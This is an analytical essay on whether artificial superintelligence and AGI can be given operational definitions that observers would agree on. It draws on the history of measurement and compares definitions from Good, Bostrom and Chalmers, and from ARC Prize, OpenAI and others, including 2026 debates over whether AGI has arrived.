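# Operational definitions of artificial superintelligence and whether observers could agree on them

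## What an operational definition is and what agreement shows

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most writers expect to come first, is AI at roughly human level across most of them. Neither description sets an exact threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, quoted in *Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, requires an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, instead compares the machine with large organisations of humans, so a system might well meet Bostrom's definition without meeting DeepMind's.

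This looseness matters when someone has to judge an actual system. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model worked on about 4,000 open problems and solved 372 of them, wholly or in part. Suppose that two competent observers read every paper and agree on every theorem. One calls the model superintelligent because no mathematics department has ever produced so much in so many fields at once. The other does not, because mathematics is only one kind of work and people chose the problems. The astrophysicist Adam Frank took roughly the second view in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026). He called the results an achievement, "full stop", but questioned the claim that superintelligence must be close, noting that humans had supplied both the problems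 and the history of earlier work on them.

An operational definition specifies which procedure to carry out and which result makes the term apply. It is the obvious way to try to define superintelligence so exactly that two observers would have to reach the same verdict. Scientists have about a century of experience with operational definitions, some of it discouraging.

### Bridgman's proposal

The idea comes from the American physicist Percy Bridgman, who reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new measures and ask what their numbers meant. Einstein's work on relativity also influenced him. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, but nobody had specified how to find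 out.

In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) began with length. To measure a house lot, one lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark and counts how many times the rod fits. Bridgman defined length as that procedure, because "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, Newton's absolute time was meaningless rather than false, because nobody could name an operation for measuring it. Bridgman also recognized that the simple procedure leaves out a lot. The rod must be at a standard temperature, and if the object is a moving street car, someone must decide how to jump aboard with the stick. Nobody can lay rods to a star, so astronomers infer its distance from light, and Bridgman held that a different procedure strictly deserves a different name.

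His demand for detail is the part that applies most directly to AI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Two observers who interpret these differently can disagree about a system without noticing why. Anyone who drafts an operational definition has to state these choices explicitly.

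### How thermometers came to agree

Temperature was once a vague term too. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang reconstructed how it became a measured quantity in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that makers marked their thermometers only by "Standards kept by each particular Workman" (quoted in NYU's lecture slides *Inventing Temperature*). It took work to make even the boiling point of water a common standard, as *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) retells from Chang's book. In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee because the best thermometers of the day disagreed by several degrees Fahrenheit about where water boils. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively.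 Investigators got a dependable fixed point only by specifying the vessel and the pressure, and by hanging the thermometer in the steam instead of the water.

Thermometers that agree at two fixed points can still disagree in between. A table in the NYU slides compares mercury, alcohol and water thermometers, each marked at 0 and 100 and divided evenly between those points. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. To tell which is right, one must know how each liquid expands as it warms, and learning that requires a thermometer already known to be right.

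In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault got around this circle by no longer trying to show which instrument read the true temperature. Instead, he checked whether instruments of one type agreed with each other when he varied their construction. Mercury thermometers failed this test, since at 350°C on an air thermometer, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. This showed that air thermometers were more consistent but, as Granados Mateo points out, did not prove them correct. Regnault also still had to judge when he had tried enough variations.

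Better evidence came from different methods that gave nearly the same result. A decade earlier, the physicist Claude Pouillet had measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which infers temperature from an electric current, and got −40.5°C. According to the NYU slides, six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. The two methods have little in common, so they were unlikely to share an error.

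Bridgman's rule cannot make sense of this success. If each procedure defines its own concept, the thermocouple and the alcohol thermometer never measured the same thing, and they could not have contradicted each other however far apart their readings were. Two tests of superintelligence could never conflict either, since each would define a separate concept. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with an endless number of different concepts of temperature and length. Donald Gillies added that nobody could sensibly ask whether a measuring method was any good, because the method would be correct by definition.

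Bridgman had always allowed procedures that agree wherever their ranges overlap to share a name, though only as a practical convenience. In 1938 he conceded that equating meaning with operations was "obviously going too far" if taken out of context. A weaker claim is still worth keeping. On the philosopher Uljana Feest's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, scientists who offer operational definitions are "partially and temporarily" specifying how they use a word, by naming the evidence they will accept for it. The word keeps the rest of its meaning, so a critic can still argue that somebody chose the wrong procedure.

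Chang thinks that thinking operationally is most valuable when people extend a concept to conditions where the old instruments fail. The English potter Josiah Wedgwood had kilns hot enough to vaporise mercury, so he based a temperature scale on how much pieces of clay shrank in them. When he later converted it to Fahrenheit, his air furnace came out at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell could see without a better thermometer that some of Wedgwood's numbers were wrong. Wedgwood had put silver's melting point at four and a half times red heat, but anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red.

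Superintelligence poses a similar measurement problem. Most of the tests people trust were designed for human performance, and a system that beats every human is beyond their range. Somebody can always devise an exact new scale for that range, but to tell whether it measures more of the same thing, people need rougher knowledge, like Daniell's, that connects it to the old one.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

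Psychologists distinguish between a test's reliability and its validity. Reliability is the degree to which observers who use the same definition reach the same verdict, which can be measured with statistics such as kappa. Validity is the degree to which the test measures what people mean by the term. Regnault's comparisons were about reliability, and a very reliable test can still have very little validity.

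The quarrel over intelligence testing in the 1920s shows how observers could agree on a measurement and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote a sentence that critics have quoted ever since, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He had reason to trust the scores, because people who retook a test could not change their results much, and a different test ranked them in nearly the same order. But he also mentioned competent army surgeons who had scored low. He explained that the tests measure something like power, the amount of work done in a given time, and that these men had taken longer to learn their profession. Examiners could all have agreed on a surgeon's low score, but they would have been wrong to conclude from it that he was unfit to operate.

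Brock (2026) argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that Boring "conceded the whole game" with that sentence, which seems too harsh. Boring called the definition narrow, wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word, and meant the definition to stand only until further observation allowed them to extend it. That is close to what Feest describes. The harm comes later, when people forget these qualifications and read the everyday meaning of "intelligence" into the score.

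The journalist Walter Lippmann had been attacking the tests in the same magazine. In *The Mystery of the "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) observed that a foot rule can be checked against a standard foot in Washington, and that people know how to isolate length in soldiers and bricks alike. He thought intelligence tests were a different sort of measure and looked like a foot rule only because they yield numbers. A week later, in *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, he imagined a committee of sports experts ordered to measure, in one hour, any man's athletic capacity for his whole career. If the committee settled on push-ups, judges would hardly ever differ over the count, but the best marathon runner in the country might come near the bottom.

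Observers could just as easily all agree that superintelligent systems exist if the term meant systems that beat every human at chess, since such systems have existed for years. CeSIA estimates that chess engines cover roughly 0.01% of cognitive tasks. It is harder to get the same agreement while keeping "nearly all cognitive tasks" in the definition.

"Far exceeds" raises a separate problem because it refers to the size of a gap. Brock takes up the psychologist Joel Michell's argument that assigning numbers to something does not show that it comes in amounts. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. The scale can therefore show that one mineral is harder than another, but not whether it is much harder. Test scores may likewise rank an AI system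 above every human with perfect reliability and still not define the size of the gap.

Agreement is still worth having. If two observers apply a definition to the same evidence and one answers "yes" while the other answers "no", at least one of them is mistaken or the definition is incomplete. Regnault rejected mercury thermometers on the same principle, because their readings disagreed with one another.

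### Facts, meanings and borderline cases

When observers do split, it helps to ask what would end the dispute.

Sometimes observers disagree about the facts, and more checking would settle the dispute, though the work is tedious. Within four days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal in frontier mathematics. An observer with the original list therefore has different evidence from one with the corrected list. A program called Lean had verified the whole proof for 42% of the results, so people only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

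Tests can't settle a disagreement about what a term means. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump proposed at the United Nations that frontier AI be called "super intelligence". Two months later, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. On the president's usage, it already existed, and running tests together would not have resolved the difference. The term AGI has had the same problem. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser) describes how its meaning has drifted from its use in technical papers. Aguilera Briones notes that when researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, critics largely accepted their account of what the model did but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence. Only a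 decision about the word can end such an argument, and an operational definition is one way to make that decision. People who dislike the decision will then object more specifically that the test is invalid.

Observers who agree on the facts and the definition can still disagree over a borderline case, such as whether a partial result counts as "solved". OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model solved about 6% of the 4,000 problems if only full solutions count, and about 9% if every result counts. This can look like a dispute over data even though both observers have read the same papers.

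A formula moves the borderline without removing it. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines superintelligence partly by a margin over teams of human experts. Tasks fall into families, and for each family the margin is

$$m = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the system's average lead over the experts, $s$ is the spread of that lead from task to task, and $n$ is the number of tasks. The suggested cut-off is 2, and a superintelligent system must clear it in every family. Imagine one that clears it everywhere except in a single family, where it gets 1.9. An observer who applies the rule as written says no. Another points out that a repeat of the test could easily give 2.1, and prefers to say that nobody can tell yet. The definition would need a further rule, on retests or on a third verdict, before the two had to agree.

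The number of tasks can also change the verdict. A system with an average lead of 1 point and a spread of 10 has a margin of 0.5 on 25 tasks, so it fails. On 400 tasks, the same lead and spread give a margin of 2, so it passes. The formula measures how sure one can be that the system is ahead of the experts, rather than how far ahead it is, which is what "far exceeds" was about.

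## Why observers disagree about whether AGI has arrived

Observers have had much more practice judging AGI than superintelligence. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" while congratulating OpenAI on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as Roytburg reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes reasoning tests, found that the same model solved nearly all of its newest test. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

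Huang sells the chips that such models run on, which may explain part of the disagreement. But people with nothing to sell also disagree, mostly because they define AGI by different criteria.

### What the definitions count

The most familiar definitions of AGI are based on task performance. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped popularise the term, defines AGI as an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". Kahn (2026) quotes this definition in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI,'* and asks which things and which people it refers to. The AI researcher David Krueger, interviewed in Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), requires an AI "able to do anything a human can". A system that lacked one rare human skill could meet Legg's definition but not Krueger's.

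In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI used AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties the term to something society cares about, but Aguilera Briones objects that economic value is not a cognitive property. A firm may replace a clerk with a machine that is worse but much cheaper, and some kinds of thinking have no labour market. "Most" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to occupations, hours or wages.

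The economist Basil Halperin would look for AGI in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. He told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise them by about one point, and Astra's release hardly moved them. That is good evidence about what investors expect, but weaker evidence about whether the Charter's definition has been met. A system able to do most paid work might sit largely unused, and the Charter does not specify whether the ability alone is enough.

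*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by cognitive abilities and requires a system to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each of ten domains is worth ten points, and only a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

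| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning new information and retain it. A system that scores zero on it can get at most 90 points overall. Weighting the ten domains equally is a judgement call, but it doesn't affect which systems pass, because passing requires full marks in every domain. The weights only affect how close a system seems to passing. If storage counted for half the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would still fail, but its score would drop from 57 to about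 32.

Two assessors could still score the same model differently. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but supply no fixed dataset. They invite anyone to assess a system by hand and to add the best tests available at the time. The project's website gives totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5, the newer of which came out a year before the model Huang was praising. Assessors could also compare the model with different groups of people. Google DeepMind proposed its own list of ten faculties in March 2026. Kahn reports that its researchers would compare a system with the median of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, which is probably a lower standard than "well-educated".

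François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks a system should be judged by how efficiently it learns rather than by what it already knows. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that people can, "as efficiently as a human can". Its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed for each level.

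AI systems became nearly perfect at this within months. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July 2026. By 17 November GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, and the best models from Google and Anthropic were above 97%.

Even so, Astra's result depends on the test conditions. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% on a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. Observers who agree would conclude that Astra fell well short, while those who think a model should have its usual memory aids would conclude that it nearly finished the test.

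Observers can also disagree about what "efficiently" means. With the memory aids, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had originally compared systems with the second-best human, but *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck then had too much influence on scores. Astra's lead would presumably be smaller against that player. Astra looks even less efficient when measured by cost. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, enough to pay for almost 1,500 human attempts at ARC Prize's rate of roughly $12.78 per game before bonuses.

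### One claim under five definitions

Aguilera Briones has tried to compare such definitions systematically. The resulting framework, DAF-AGI, rates definitions rather than AI systems, and it asks how well each would serve to settle a public dispute. A definition gets a low, partial or high rating on five criteria:

- whether it can become a test on whose outcome competent parties would agree;
- whether it requires breadth, either across domains that somebody fixed in advance or through transfer to conditions new to the system;
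- whether it makes clear if the system must set its own goals (either answer is acceptable, and silence rates low);
- whether it specifies the standard to reach, including which humans and at what;
- whether the rule keeps its meaning over time, so that nobody can change it after seeing the results.

Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. The claim is a reconstruction of arguments common between 2023 and 2025, and the evidence comes from sources from 2024 and 2025.

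| What the definition counts | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable | Is the claim right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | partial | low | low | low | low | Yes, if one accepts the tasks as broad enough |
| Economic substitution (OpenAI's Charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | Cannot tell |
| Place on a scale of levels (Google DeepMind) | partial | high | high | partial | partial | No, only "Emerging" AGI |
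| Psychometric profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | high | high | partial | high | partial | No |
| Efficiency at learning skills (ARC-AGI) | high | high | partial | high | partial | No |

The claim therefore meets only the task-performance definition. It cannot be judged under the Charter without evidence that machines have replaced labour on a large scale. Aguilera Briones also considers the view that no single definition is available or even desirable, which provides no way to judge the claim.

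Much of the claim's appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use it too, but they require a system to match the adult across the whole profile, and GPT-5 could not store long-term memories. People who make the claim borrow this standard but count only the tasks on which AI outperforms the adult. A defender may answer that the strict definitions require too much, because a system that does most of what employers pay educated adults to do should not also need a human-like memory or a talent for puzzles. Aguilera Briones grants that this argument has force. However, it is an argument for choosing a different definition, and its proponents should present it as one.

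The ARC-AGI verdict has become outdated the fastest. Aguilera Briones relied on the best entry's score of 24% on the private tasks of a 2025 competition using ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the test. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), that entry spent only $0.20 per task on computing, so its score did not measure what the strongest models could do with unlimited spending. GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

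The "no" has not become a "yes", because ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI, and it is already considering what harder tests should cover. That suggests a weakness in the first criterion. ARC-AGI gets a high rating because it has fixed tasks and clear conditions for success, so observers will agree on a score. But they can use the score only to rule AGI out, since even after a perfect score they would need another test.

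DAF-AGI also includes an audit of who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, which outsiders can check or contest the result, and who may revise the rule. The audit does not rate the answers, and Aguilera Briones stresses that an author's interest in a definition does not make it false. OpenAI wrote the Charter and could gain from either verdict. Announcing AGI helps to raise money, while a delay may limit the company's regulatory and contractual exposure (its contract with Microsoft once tied commercial rights to AGI). The Charter names nobody to certify the result. Hendrycks and colleagues have no documented financial stake in a verdict, but they did the scoring themselves. ARC Prize runs an open competition but controls the tasks.

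Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the claim, set the criteria and assigned these ratings, and no second rater has checked whether they would reach the same table. Aguilera Briones provides decision rules that would make such a check possible and acknowledges that inter-rater reliability is untested. The paper is good evidence that definitions can lead to conflicting verdicts on the same systems, because that follows from the published texts. The individual ratings are much less certain. For example, a reader might well rate the psychometric definition only partly testable, because it leaves the choice of test materials open.

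### The arguments of 2026

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by four academics in *Nature* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), was the year's most discussed case for AGI. They started from a common informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and argued that we should judge machines' intelligence from behaviour, as we judge each other's. Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, lists three tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation, expert work such as gold-medal olympiad performance, and revolutionary scientific discovery. Frontier models had reached the first two. Chen and colleagues thought it unfair to demand the third, since few humans reach it.

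Several philosophers replied below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and further tests of the models would not answer most of their objections. Tim Maudlin recalled the old example of an enormous look-up table that stores a suitable answer to everything anyone could type. It would behave perfectly, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concluded that it matters how a system produces its answers, and that knowing a speaker is an unaided human is proper evidence about how they produce theirs. He and Chen and colleagues disagree about what "general intelligence" means, since they use it for what a system can do and he uses it partly for how the system does it.

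In the philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), Daniel Story objects that the article switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same. The article defines AGI by the tasks humans can do, but when critics mention tasks that need a body, it calls the objection anthropocentric.

Other disputes that year partly reflect different definitions, though they look factual. Krueger thinks models are not AGI partly because they hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements. Chen and colleagues accept that models hallucinate but reply that humans have false memories too. They also concede that models do not form independent goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when somebody asked. Will Conner found this argument far too quick, since general intelligence might require the ability to form new goals in new situations. OpenAI's Charter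 requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so the lack of independent goals could disqualify these models under its definition.

The sharpest disagreement of this kind is over whether intelligence depends on how fast a system learns. Models need far more examples than children do, but Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. Chollet defines intelligence as the speed of learning, so the two sides could agree on every figure about training data and still reach opposite conclusions about whether AGI has arrived.

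Disagreements of fact were rarer and easier to resolve. Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI" and described asking GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, which it did, but only with three hours of his supervision. Huang, however, had been talking about its successor, Astra. Halperin could repeat the task with Astra to find out how much supervision it needs, but that would not settle how much a system can need and still count as AGI.

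Huang's declarations are harder to assess because the definition behind them kept changing. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang replied, adding that Fridman had not said the company must keep that value forever. Two observers could accept Fridman's definition and still disagree about whether it applies to a company that reached $1 billion only briefly. Whether an AI could do even that was also an open factual question, since no AI had been shown to build such a company. In the same interview Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

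Jensen Huang did not define AGI when he declared in September that it had arrived. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to the consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote "welcome to the AGI era", according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very sloppy term" the year before, around the time he said the company knew how to build it.

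Marcus has helped write two definitions of AGI that set different bars. He co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard. He also drew up a list of ten requirements with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, which includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Very few well-educated adults could do that. Forrester objects that several items on the list look more like superintelligence, and this seems right.

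Forrester's verdict on Astra shows how analysts could apply the same written criteria to the same facts and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In August 2025, Forrester defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It expected AGI to come in stages and described the first, "competent AGI", as effective within a specific domain under close supervision. Thirteen months later, it concluded that Astra had reached this stage and that AGI had therefore arrived. Forrester deserves credit for committing to criteria in advance. But by its own account, Astra barely passed the threshold on two of the three abilities, and what the model learned disappeared at the end of each session. Forrester does not explain why two out of three is enough, or how a system that needs close supervision in one domain can count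 as acting autonomously across several.

### How wording moves forecasts

People who forecast AGI face the same problem before any system exists to argue about. A survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, which Aguilera Briones cites, shows this. When asked about unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the researchers gave a median date of 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. When asked about the full automation of labour, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

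The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The researchers knew the same things about AI whichever question they answered. Their predictions are now of historical interest, but they still show that changing the wording of a question can move a forecast by decades.

Newer forecasts vary just as much, though for more than one reason. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong forecasting record, in 2047. On 25 November, Legg gave a provisional 65% chance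 that "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

Wording explains only part of the difference of about two decades. Legg is one person with a long record of optimism about AGI, and he answered half a year later, after models had improved a great deal. But the milestones also differ greatly. Legg has described matching what people can typically do as the "natural minimum bar" for AGI, whereas the panel had to imagine a system that beats the top tenth of lawyers, accountants and other knowledge workers. The same person could expect the first in 2027 and the second in 2050 without contradiction. Chen and colleagues would say that a version of the first arrived before either forecast.

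## What definitions of superintelligence say, and which humans they compare with

Definitions of superintelligence require a system to do better than people, but they differ over which people. Some compare the system with the cleverest individuals, one with a group the size of a whole research field, and others with "humans", without specifying which. When Meta reorganised its AI work around superintelligence in 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that the word had no agreed formal definition. Informal definitions date back to the 1960s, but their authors were mostly defining a term to use in an argument, not designing a test.

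### From Good to Chalmers

The statistician I. J. Good wrote the earliest definition that people still quote. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

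That argument requires much less than the definition does. A system that excelled at designing machines but wrote bad poetry could start the explosion without being ultraintelligent in Good's sense. Good may not have thought this difference important, because he expected the step from ordinary human ability to ultraintelligence to be short. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

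Good also recognised that a chess program might defeat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he called "a hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game to make memorised openings useless. He expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working closely together until an ultraintelligent machine existed, but he didn't specify in his definition whether the clever man could use a machine.

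Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote of "greater than human intelligence" but set no threshold for it. He listed four ways it might arise, and two of them include people in the result. A computer network might "wake up" together with its users, or people might be linked so closely to computers that they count as superhuman. In these cases it is hard to separate the superintelligence from the humans it is compared with. Vinge remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. An observer in 1993 who let the humans use computers would therefore have set a much higher standard than one who did not.

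Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, from a "strong" kind that he found hard to describe precisely. He illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts would produce any human insight.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include social skills and wisdom as well as scientific creativity. Most later writers adapted this definition. Although companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, Bostrom excluded them because he did not regard them as intellects and because they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For instance, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

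Bostrom's wording changed. In 2009 he wrote for the website Edge of outperforming the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain", so an observer could excuse a failure by calling the domain insignificant. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, refers to "humans" instead of "the best human brains", the phrase in the earlier versions. Perhaps he did not intend to lower the standard, but the later definition, taken literally, is easier to meet.

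The book also describes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is best at work that they can divide among themselves.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice. It need not be better or faster at the rest.

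Under the separate standard for the collective form, a system's overall performance must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Today's companies still do not qualify, since they are current cognitive systems. But the word "current" makes the standard depend on when someone applies it. A collective that vastly outstripped the organisations of 2014 might not outstrip those of 2026, which use AI that the earlier ones did not have.

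Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, is the only one of these early writers to attempt a size for the gap. The philosopher used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. As a suggestion, he put AI++ at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If $I$ is a measure of intelligence, the condition is

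$$I(\text{system}) - I(\text{human}) \geq I(\text{human}) - I(\text{mouse})$$

Chalmers acknowledged that this condition assumes a single measure that applies to any system. The differences between scores must also be meaningful, unlike those on the Mohs scale, which only ranks minerals by hardness. Suppose the mouse scores 1, the human 10 and the system 20. The system leads the human by 10 points and the human leads the mouse by 9, so the system passes. Taking the base-10 logarithm of each score gives 0, 1 and about 1.3. The ranking is the same, but the system now leads the human by only about 0.3 and the human leads the mouse by 1, so the system fails. Two observers could therefore agree on the ranking of all three and still disagree about whether the system passes.

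Chalmers also stipulated that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence, which conflicts with Bostrom's book. A program that thinks exactly like one good researcher but a thousand times faster would finish ten years of work in under four days. Bostrom would class it as a speed superintelligence and Vinge as only weakly superhuman, while Chalmers would consider it no more intelligent than the researcher. Bostrom had warned in an online *FAQ* (1998) that the line between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut.

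### How companies use the word

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper defined superintelligence as systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI", according to Patheos' *OpenAI's Proposed "Industrial Policy"*, which quotes the paper's opening. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, also gave the standard as the smartest humans but left out their AI assistance. On the same day, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) explained the word differently, as software that outperforms humans "at all kinds of tasks". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduces the paper, uses the word without defining it.

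Omitting the clause that lets humans use AI makes a large difference, but the clause is ambiguous even when it is included, because OpenAI did not specify which AI they may use. If they can consult the system under test, they can always submit its answer, so it will beat them only when they make that answer worse. If they can use only older AI, the standard rises with every new release, so an unchanged system might qualify one year and fail the next.

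OpenAI's definition also doesn't specify a range of tasks. *AI progress and recommendations* says that existing systems could outperform the smartest humans at some of the hardest intellectual competitions, but were "still spikey" and had serious weaknesses. An observer who overlooked the assistance clause could take that description as proof that superintelligence had arrived, while one who assumed that the definition covers nearly all tasks would take it as proof that it had not.

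Meta uses the word more loosely. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, refers to "superintelligence beyond human capacity" and imagines a "superintelligent lawyer" and a "cybersecurity superintelligence". Each would be superhuman in one field, which Good and Bostrom did not consider enough for superintelligence. Much of what he promises does not require superhuman ability. Osmonbekov (2026), reporting on the essay in August, described a "domestic vision" of an assistant that is present while its owner is sleeping, lifting weights or baking.

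One of Zuckerberg's examples, the tutor with "a PhD in every subject" that he promises everyone, is hard to classify. The tutor would have broader knowledge than any living person, but specialists might still know more than it does in their own subjects. Bostrom's 1998 definition would exclude such a tutor, because it requires a system to beat the best brains in each field. Genewein and colleagues, however, write that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would "arguably" be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between what they call AGI and ASI.

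### Beating every human

Google DeepMind had proposed a more exact standard three years earlier in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper rates a system's performance separately from its generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A Competent system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and a Virtuoso one the 99th. A Superhuman system "outperforms 100% of humans". A system that does so on a wide range of non-physical tasks is an artificial superintelligence, while one that does so on a single task is Superhuman Narrow AI, the category in which the paper puts the chess engine Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

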